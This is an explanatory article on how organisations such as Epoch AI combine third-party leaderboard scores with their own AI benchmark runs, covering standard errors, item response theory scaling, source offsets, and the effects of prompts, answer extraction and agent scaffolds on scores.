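# Combining third-party leaderboard results with in-house AI capability evaluations

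## Leaderboards, in-house evaluations and why they are combined

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a shared database of published evaluation results, which held more than 200,000 scores on 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026.

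Organisations that track AI capability cannot run every test themselves, so they run some and copy other scores from elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this openly, and its benchmarking hub presents scores from its own runs and from outside sources. An in-house evaluation is a test run by the organisation that combines the scores. A third-party leaderboard belongs to a body that neither built the models nor combines the scores.

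### How a benchmark score comes about

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, each with four options. An evaluator tests a model on it using a harness, which is software that sends a benchmark's tasks to a model, collects the answers and scores them. The UK AI Security Institute built one such harness, Inspect, which Epoch AI uses for its own runs.

For each question, the harness fills a prompt template with the question and its options and sends it to the model over the internet, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The model reasons in text and ends with a line such as "Answer: C". The harness finds that line, compares the letter with the key and records a one for a match or a zero otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these results. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, which is why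 one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can complete a task rather than answer a question. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and must repair the fault. The harness then runs the project's tests, and the repair counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

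A language model only produces text, so another program has to open files, run commands and show the model the results. This program is called a scaffold, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory and retries that let the model act as an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a scaffold. A score on a benchmark that requires these actions therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about testing "an agent".

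Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", while many developers use "harness" for everything in an agent except the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clear up the confusion. Here, "harness" means only the testing software.

### How much of a score is chance

Give the same model a different 198 questions of the same kind and it will get a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

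$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For a model that answers 77% of GPQA Diamond correctly, p(1−p) is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Dividing by 198 gives 0.00089, and the square root of that is 0.03, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 71% to 83%. With 5,000 questions the standard error would be 0.6 points.

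The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. They are not independent when, for example, a reading test asks many questions about each passage, because a model that misreads a passage will miss several at once. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gives.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula suits the wider population. For the fixed benchmark, it gives an interval that is too wide because it allows for variation from drawing new questions, while the benchmark's questions stay the same.

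When two organisations test one model on the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions, the choice of questions affects both scores equally, so chance should separate the scores by less than the standard error formula suggests. The remaining chance difference comes from the model's inconsistency from one run to the next, which averaging repeated runs reduces. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, inconsistency makes up two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) in a single run. Averaging two runs cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

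Comparing two models by their total scores adds uncertainty, because both scores have error. If each has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and the scores must differ by more than 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. An analyst who has both models' answers to each question can estimate the difference more precisely, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and this shared variation cancels out. According to Batzner and colleagues, published results rarely include this detail, so an analyst who copies totals from a leaderboard usually loses the extra precision.

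Small leads on a leaderboard are therefore often noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

### Who runs the test

Leaderboards look much the same on the page, but the scores on them come about in four quite different ways.

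On some leaderboards, the operator runs every model itself. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, does this for its Intelligence Index, whose version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company tests all models under identical conditions, automatically retries failed requests up to 30 times, and doesn't publish results distorted by persistent failures. This kind of leaderboard is the closest to an in-house evaluation run by someone else, and a reader who trusts the company's settings can compare any two models' scores.

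Other leaderboard operators accept submissions. One example is the leaderboard for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. According to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the submitter runs every task at least five times under standard time and resource limits, then uploads the complete record. Software checks that the record is complete and uses the right version of the tasks, a language model examines the transcripts, and administrators decide whether to publish. Each row gives the score of a model with a particular scaffold, and the top entry is GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI, at 83.4%. The board also marks the entries that a member of its own team ran, so a single table can contain both outside submissions and the operator's own results.

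SWE-bench's original leaderboard accepts any system that resolves the software problems, however elaborate. A "Bash Only" leaderboard, added later, lets people compare the models themselves because every model works through the same minimal scaffold.

A leaderboard's keeper may also run no tests and simply collate the results that developers have announced. On There's AI For That's *Terminal-Bench Hard* page, the leading rows are all labelled "Self-reported". A self-reported result is one that the model's developer measured and published, and it is still self-reported when a third-party site lists it.

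Finally, some leaderboards have no answer key. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users vote between two models' answers, and Arena converts the votes into a rating. Because this rating is not a percentage, the formula above doesn't apply to it, and it can't simply be averaged with exam-type scores.

Whoever maintains a leaderboard may not have run the tests it reports. The database format of Batzner and colleagues has a field that records whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record ran the test.

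### Why anyone combines the two

Cost is the most obvious reason to combine leaderboard results with in-house evaluations. When the Terminal-Bench team ran version 4.0 of its benchmark, a single leaderboard run used 6.5 billion tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) for Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion for Claude Sonnet 5. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few evaluators can afford. Their estimate is deliberately low and leaves out agentic tests and repeated runs. Epoch AI lists prohibitive expense among its criteria for choosing which outside benchmarks to include.

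Combining sources greatly expands the hub's contents. Epoch AI uses its scores to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for each model. *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the index: 13 are run by Epoch AI, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 come from developers' reports. An index restricted to in-house results would lose more than three quarters of its benchmarks.

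Third-party scores also cover models that the evaluator has not tested or cannot test. Epoch AI has no in-house results for PaLM or Gopher, two older Google models, because it never had access to them. Similarly, an AI developer can run hundreds of private benchmarks on its own models, but it needs results for its rivals' models to compare them. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, according to a page of secondary notes titled *Epoch AI*.

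Leaderboards also add independence. When a developer reports only its own measurements, it is assessing its own work, and outside scores give readers results it did not produce. Independent evaluators can use published scores to check their own set-up, since a wildly different score may point to a bug. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to consider whether others have reported results on it, since these help with validation and context. Third-party leaderboards vary in how independent they are, and some have ties to developers. For example, grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers help pay for the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, though this is no sign of bias in the scores.

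People use the combined figures for several purposes, which need different levels of precision. Epoch AI wants researchers and policymakers to be able to see the state of the art and how fast it is advancing, and to compare models by country of origin, training compute or whether anyone can download them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects evaluation reports to inform decisions about buying and deploying AI systems. An error of 3 points barely affects a trend line that climbs 40 points in a year, but it can easily reverse a choice between two products.

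### The argument for merging

Epoch AI combines leaderboard results with its own evaluations. For example, its *Terminal-Bench* page takes Terminal-Bench 2.0 data from the benchmark's own leaderboard. The chart there shows every submitted pairing of scaffold and model, but Epoch AI's model pages list only the best pairing's score for each model version. They show that score beside GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI measured itself, and a reader will take both as facts about the same model.

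The case for reading them that way has five premises:

1. **The same test was given.** Both sources used the same tasks, with prompts, scaffold, time limits and scoring similar enough that a model would do equally well under either.
2. **The same model took it.** The name on the leaderboard refers to the system that the in-house evaluator tested or would have tested. Version drift, a change over time in something that keeps its name, would break this premise if it affected the model. In a benchmark or a harness it would break the premise above.
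3. **Reporting was honest and complete.** Whoever ran the test published what they found, and did not pick the best of several attempts or leave out the models that did badly.
4. **The score reflects ability.** The model earned its marks by doing what the benchmark is meant to measure. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data or in material the model can reach during the test, is one way for this to fail.
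5. **The scales can be linked.** Where the sources used different benchmarks or conditions, enough models or benchmarks appear in both sets of results to show how a score in one translates into a score in the other. These shared items are the anchors.

If the premises about the test, the model and the reporting all hold, an outside score differs from the in-house score it replaces only by chance, and the two can go in one column. If any premise fails, there may be a source offset, which is the difference, apart from chance, between the scores two sources would give the same model on the same benchmark. Suppose a leaderboard's conditions add 5 points to every model's score, and a developer compares its own model, tested in-house, with rivals' scores from that leaderboard. Every rival then looks 5 points better than it should. Testing on more questions would shrink the standard error but not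 the offset.

If an offset is the same for every model, an analyst can estimate it from the anchors and subtract it. Linking the scales in this way can sometimes correct for a failure of the same-test premise. If the offset varies from model to model, a single correction will be wrong for most of them.

The premise about ability differs from the others because in-house scores depend on it just as much as leaderboard scores do. If two evaluators give the same contaminated test to the same model, both will overstate what the model can do, even if they report honestly and get the same score. Replication, in which a second party reruns a test to try to obtain the published score, will therefore not expose this fault if the second party uses the same questions. It can expose the other faults, but only if the first party left adequate provenance, which is a record of who produced the score and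 with which model, settings, software and data.

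## Putting scores from different sources on one scale

A model's average score depends on which tests it took. In a table that Epoch AI publishes, the original GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, for an average of 46.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, scores 91% on GSM8K and has no Mock AIME score in the table, so its average is 91%. The two models did about equally well on the only test they share, yet Qwen's average is almost double GPT-4's. GPT-5 would also rank below Qwen, because it averages 56% from scores of 87% on Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

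Comparing models only on shared tests avoids this, but many pairs, such as GPT-5 and Qwen in that table, have no test in common. Such gaps are normal in pooled data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined Epoch AI's own results with outside ones, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

A fair comparison has to account for how hard each test is. The average failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty because, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, difficulty also depends on how capable the failing models were. If only the strongest models take a hard test, their scores will make it look easy.

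### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains, a common extension also gives each question a slope, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

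Ho and colleagues apply the extended form to AI, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. Their equation is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

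Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Methodology* show how the slope affects expected scores. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, applying the logistic function to 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, applying it to 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, gives 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

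The equation also works backwards. If a model's score is p, then

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm here is the log-odds of the score. It is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.94 at 95%. Near the ends of the range, a small change in the score means a large change in log-odds, and so in estimated capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple version of the index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's capability to within about 0.75 points either way, but a score of 95% only to within about 4.

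Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they expect scores to rise roughly linearly with capability, except where a test is much too hard or too easy. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well.

A bolder assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average, which is good but still allows some models to be stronger on particular kinds of task. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. This makes pooled results harder to interpret, because a model that beats its prediction on an outside leaderboard may be good at that kind of task or may have had an easier version of the test, and the total score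 doesn't show which.

### How Ho and colleagues fit the model

Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty for large parameter values. This penalty, known as regularisation, keeps estimates from becoming extreme where data are sparse. A standard program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the total stops falling, which takes a few seconds. The researchers leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models had implausibly high or low estimated capabilities.

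The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so both have to be chosen, as with a temperature scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the predictions too. Halving the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Fixing the scale with a different benchmark made very little difference to the results.

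A model's error bar shows how far its estimated capability can move from the best-fit value before the total error rises by 5%. If the scores constrain the estimate tightly, a small move is enough and the bar is short. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, the bar has no stated probability. The calculation also takes the scores as given, so a model with ten consistently inflated scores could have a short bar in the wrong place.

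Using benchmark totals makes far more data usable, but the result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If an analyst splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately, that benchmark gets roughly double the weight, even though no model has answered any more questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation but a different fitting method. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. The estimation starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, and doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training compute. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. In one table of leading models, Epoch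 AI put OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

The fit estimates each benchmark's noise level from how widely scores scatter around their predictions, and gives noisier benchmarks less weight. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two values are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, because the fit uses all the data together.

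The index covers 264 models released since 2023. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that blind guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known faults in the questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors, so Epoch AI scales those scores up to make the highest achievable score count as 100%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different amounts of thinking or different companies' servers, Epoch AI uses the highest. This suits the aim of measuring the upper end of a model's abilities, but it favours models with many scores, since luck usually inflates the highest of several noisy results. To be included, a model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling.

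Epoch AI's rules for outside data mostly concern where a score comes from. When possible, it takes scores from the official leaderboard kept by the benchmark's creators, and it relies on those creators to verify submissions. It records the source of each score and acknowledges that it knows less about how outsiders ran their tests than about its own runs. So for more than half the benchmarks in the index, the accuracy of the scores depends on whether other organisations check them.

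Epoch AI also acknowledges that selective reporting by developers could bias the index. It argues that including results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards reduces this bias, because those results are published whatever the outcome.

Neither rule ensures that the testing conditions match. Epoch AI uses consistent settings for its own runs, but Ho and colleagues note that outside results for a single benchmark generally use different scaffolds for different models. Epoch AI lists infrastructure for "apples-to-apples" score comparisons as work still to be done.

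### Why two sets of results need anchors

Suppose an in-house team tests three models on one group of benchmarks, and a leaderboard tests three other models on another group. Each set can produce a sensible scale of its own. To see whether they can be joined, add any number δ to every capability and difficulty in the leaderboard's set:

$$\alpha_b\big((C_m+\delta)-(D_b+\delta)\big) = \alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$$

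The predictions are the same as before. With δ at +20 the leaderboard's models may all beat the in-house ones, and with δ at −20 they may all lose, but both versions fit the scores equally well. Testing each model on a million more questions wouldn't help. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states the same limit for rankings built from head-to-head comparisons: if no member of one group is ever compared with a member of the other, the two groups can't be ranked against each other, however much data there is.

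Software may still print estimates comparing unconnected groups. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, warn that the starting assumptions of a Bayesian model can produce estimates for poorly supported comparisons, but cannot supply the missing evidence between unconnected groups. A penalty like the one Ho and colleagues use would probably pull both groups towards zero, making them look about equally capable without evidence from the data. Very flat starting assumptions should at least produce very wide intervals, which serve as a warning.

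Anchors are questions that appear in both tests, and they help separate differences between the groups from differences between the tests. *autopsych*, which introduces a program for analysing school tests, describes a 40-question number test for Grade 3 and a different one for Grade 4, with ten questions in common. If the older pupils do better on those ten, the difference shows how far apart the two groups are, which can then be used to work out how much harder the rest of the Grade 4 test is.

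Shared test-takers can also put two sets of scores on one scale. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes the usual procedure, which is to estimate the shared people's abilities separately from each set and then find the straight line that converts one set of estimates into the other. A line has two unknowns, a shift and a stretch, so linking two leaderboards this way takes at least two shared models of different ability. One shared benchmark can be enough if each source has tested enough models on it to estimate both its difficulty and its slope.

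Links based on few shared models are also imprecise. If a model scores 60% with a standard error of 3 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, its estimated capability has a standard error of about 1.25 index points. If that model is the only link between two sources, each source measures it with this much error, and the stretch is already known, the link has a standard error of about 1.8 points. This error shifts every model on the outside leaderboard by the same amount. Nine such anchors with independent errors would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

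### What a source offset does to the index

Anchors can link scales correctly only if an anchor means the same thing in both places. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark in-house and 71% on the same benchmark on an outside leaderboard, and the gap is too large and too repeatable to be chance. In log-odds the source offset is

$$\ln\frac{0.71}{0.29}-\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.90-0.41 = 0.49$$

If this is the model's only benchmark and the slope is an illustrative 0.1 per index point, using the outside score instead of the in-house one raises the model's estimated capability by 0.49 ÷ 0.1, or 4.9 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 4.9 points is about four months of progress.

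The effect shrinks if the model has other scores. With ten benchmarks of equal slope and noise, and scores in the middle of the range, the estimate is close to the average of ten separate readings. An error of 4.9 points in one reading then moves the estimate by about 0.5 points, or two weeks of progress. With only four scores, the minimum for the index, the same error moves the estimate by about 1.2 points.

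The offset is diluted only if it affects one benchmark, or if offsets on different benchmarks point in different directions. If outside sources inflate the same model's scores by 0.49 on all ten of its benchmarks, the error is again the full 4.9 points. The error also depends on the slope. For a model with a single benchmark, the same offset would cause an error of 6.1 points at WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 2.3 points at ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21.

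Gaps of this size occur in practice. Anthropic announced 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. After rescaling for guessing, the two scores are 53% and 40%, a gap of 0.54 in log-odds, which is slightly larger than in the worked example.

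### Splitting a benchmark by source

One remedy is to treat each source's version of the test as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. Suppose the in-house version has a difficulty of 146 and the outside conditions add 0.49 in log-odds to every model's score. At a slope of 0.1, the fit should give the outside version a difficulty of 141.1. This removes the offset, so a score of 60% in-house and a score of 71% outside both correspond to a capability of about 150.

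The way the ECI collects data already provides some of this protection. Epoch AI lists each benchmark under a single kind of source. If a leaderboard's conditions help every model equally, the benchmark gets a lower difficulty estimate than it would have in-house, and no model gains an advantage. But when submitters use their own scaffolds, or developers each test their own models, one benchmark can include scores from many sets of conditions, and a single difficulty estimate can't account for them all.

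Splitting a benchmark by source removes the anchor it provided. Before the split, a model tested in-house and a different model tested outside could be compared through the benchmark they shared. Afterwards, they can be compared only through other benchmarks or through models that both sources tested. If neither link exists, splitting removes the offset but also makes the comparison impossible, because the two sets can again shift relative to each other by any δ.

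Epoch AI makes a similar trade-off with FrontierMath. The faulty first version and the corrected second version enter the index as separate benchmarks, and if a model was tested on both, only its score on the second counts. Other benchmarks therefore have to link models tested only on the first version with those tested on the second.

A larger example comes from PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds' skills, which moved from paper to computers in 2015. Germany's average science score fell from 524 in 2012 to 509. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020) recounts that a field trial had randomly assigned pupils to paper or computer, and the computer questions had proved harder overall. PISA's analysts gave the affected questions a separate difficulty for the computer version and kept the unaffected ones as anchors to earlier years. This applies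 the split remedy question by question, which requires data on individual questions. The analysts also assumed, without verification, that the switch affected every country equally. Robitzsch and colleagues conclude that the change of medium could have had a severe effect on the estimated trends.

An analyst can also split too many benchmarks. Robitzsch and colleagues cite simulations in which countries' deviations on individual questions followed a bell curve around zero. Dropping the deviant questions from the link gave less precise trends than keeping them all, because deviations in opposite directions tend to cancel. An analyst with many shared benchmarks and small, scattered discrepancies may therefore get better results by leaving them joined and splitting only where one source's scores are consistently higher.

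There is a cheaper correction if a source is equally generous on every benchmark. The analyst can keep one difficulty per benchmark and add a single term for each source:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)+s_k\big)$$

where s_k is the offset of source k in log-odds. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a comparable correction for language models that grade other models' answers, estimating how severe each judge is. For leaderboards, a few models tested by both sources could reveal the offset, and all the shared benchmarks would then still serve as anchors for the other models. But a source can be generous on agent tasks and strict on multiple-choice questions, in which case one term per source is too few.

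None of these corrections removes an offset that differs from model to model. In their analysis of agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues separate a scaffold's effect on all models, which doesn't change their order if they all use it, from its extra effect on particular models, which can. Suppose the outside conditions raise model X by 0.8 in log-odds and model Y by 0.2. If the average increase across the leaderboard is 0.5, splitting the benchmark removes only that average. At a slope of 0.1, the benchmark still overstates X's capability by 3 points and understates Y's by 3. The error in comparing them is 6 points, the same as before the split.

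An analyst needs several models tested by both sources to tell whether the offset is the same for every model or varies between models. If three shared models show gaps of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.52, one correction will work for all of them. Gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have almost the same average, but a correction based on it would be wrong by 4 index points for two of the three models. If each score varies by 2 percentage points from run to run, gaps around this part of the scale should scatter by only about 0.13, so chance won't explain that much spread. With only one shared model and a gap of about 0.5, the analyst could not tell which case applies.

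## Whether the same test was given: prompts, scaffolds and computing resources

Two organisations can use the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions and still give different tests. Each chooses how to word the instructions and how to extract the answer from the model's reply. For agent tasks, each also chooses a scaffold and how much memory and time to allow. Any of these choices can cause a source offset, which may be too small to measure or larger than 30 points.

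Organisations sometimes use different subsets of the same benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, and Epoch AI uses 484, because some problems don't run reliably on every organisation's computers. These omissions probably have little effect on scores. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 problems it excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on SWE-bench's own Bash Only leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

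Batzner and colleagues reran the Entity-Matching test, which uses pairs of product listings, from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford University. They followed the published procedure, including the random seed that selects 1,000 examples, but got 1,000 different ones. A newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, had ordered the rows differently, so the same seed selected other rows. Because HELM numbers its examples by position, the ID numbers still matched even though none of the questions did.

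### Prompts and sampling settings

Epoch AI found four different instructions for GPQA Diamond in four public code libraries, although this should be one of the easiest benchmarks to run identically, since it needs only a question, four options and an instruction. In OpenAI's simple-evals, the instruction is to think step by step and end with a line such as "Answer: C". Groq's openbench requires the same last line but leaves out the advice to think. The code that OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models requires only a final answer of A, B, C or D, while EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness includes "Let's think step by step" and specifies no format.

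The default temperature varies too. It is 0 in lm-evaluation-harness, 0.5 in simple-evals and openbench, and 1 in the gpt-oss code. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, and at 1 it often picks a less likely one.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. This is weak evidence that prompts and temperatures have no effect, because a test with 198 questions can easily miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. But it makes a large effect unlikely for this model. Epoch AI also finds that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores generally match independent ones.

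According to Epoch AI, prompts affected older models more, which fits the unexplained 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An analyst can probably pool GPQA Diamond scores for recent reasoning models without matching the prompts, but scores from 2023 and 2024 need more care.

Instructions matter more when the model acts as an agent. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified includes an instruction not to modify the project's tests. Without it, a model might fix the bug but also rename a function and update the tests to match. The harness would then run the original tests, which use the old name, and mark a correct fix as a failure.

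### Finding and scoring the answer

Small faults in how a harness extracts a model's answer can lower the model's score substantially. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, found that its scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

Batzner and colleagues found a more complete failure in HELM's published results for Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, on a reasoning test. Every reply began with a line break, and HELM was set to cut off each reply at the first line break, so nothing remained and the model scored zero. When Batzner and colleagues ran the test on their own machines, the replies were kept, and the model scored low but above zero.

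In the best-known disagreement between harnesses, from 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, with HELM and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness. HELM checked which letter the model wrote, while lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities the model assigned to the complete answers. A model that would write the correct letter may still assign a higher probability to the text of a wrong answer. A reader comparing one model's HELM score with another model's lm-evaluation-harness score could have mistaken this 15-point gap for a difference in ability.

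Evaluators now usually read the written answer, so that cause is rarer. But some newer benchmarks rely on a second language model. It grades the answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and plays the customer on tau-bench, a test of customer service. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can substantially affect the score.

Two sources can also use one name for different metrics. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. The calculation starts from the total loss L, which adds up how improbable the model found each piece of the text, and then divides by the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others count it in words:

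$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}}, \qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

Batzner and colleagues report perplexity per token and per word for two models on the same text. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and OPT-6.7B has 10.86 and 12.29. Each model's two figures come from the same total loss, divided by the number of tokens or the number of words. Converting between them requires knowing how many tokens the model uses per word, which the ratio of the logarithms puts at about 1.28 for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. Two sources can therefore report different perplexities without either making a mistake, and no single correction would convert a whole leaderboard.

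### How much the scaffold matters

On agent tasks, the scaffold can change a score much more than the prompt did on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15.

On a long task, the record of commands and results can outgrow what the model can read at once, and the scaffold determines which parts to keep. It also determines when the attempt ends and what the model sees when a command fails. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that recovery from errors depends mostly on the scaffold, which it calls the harness. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't react to an error message that the scaffold doesn't show it.

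*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzes SWE-bench's leaderboard and finds a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds, while the top 30 entries span only 8.8 points. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark concludes that the scaffold affects performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

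Leaderboard entries make a poor experiment because different teams submitted them at different times and with different amounts of effort. Even the scaffold's name doesn't identify exactly what was run. Three entries that combine Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold called epam-ai-run solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison with preregistered hypotheses and methods. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Each model had three attempts at each question with each scaffold. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plans the work, carries it out and reviews it. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a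 plan without using tools and then follows it.

Claude Opus 4.7's score differed most between scaffolds. On the harder questions it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of 28 points. These scores exclude many runs with the two planning scaffolds that crashed because of an error in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the scaffolds didn't cause the crashes, but it assumes that the lost runs would have gone about as well as the others. The scaffolds also had different tools (a web browser for ReAct, a search tool and a text editor for the other two), so planning may explain only part of the difference.

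Several other comparisons found small effects. METR tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex beat its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the token budget in case Claude Code needed more tokens, but the result barely changed.

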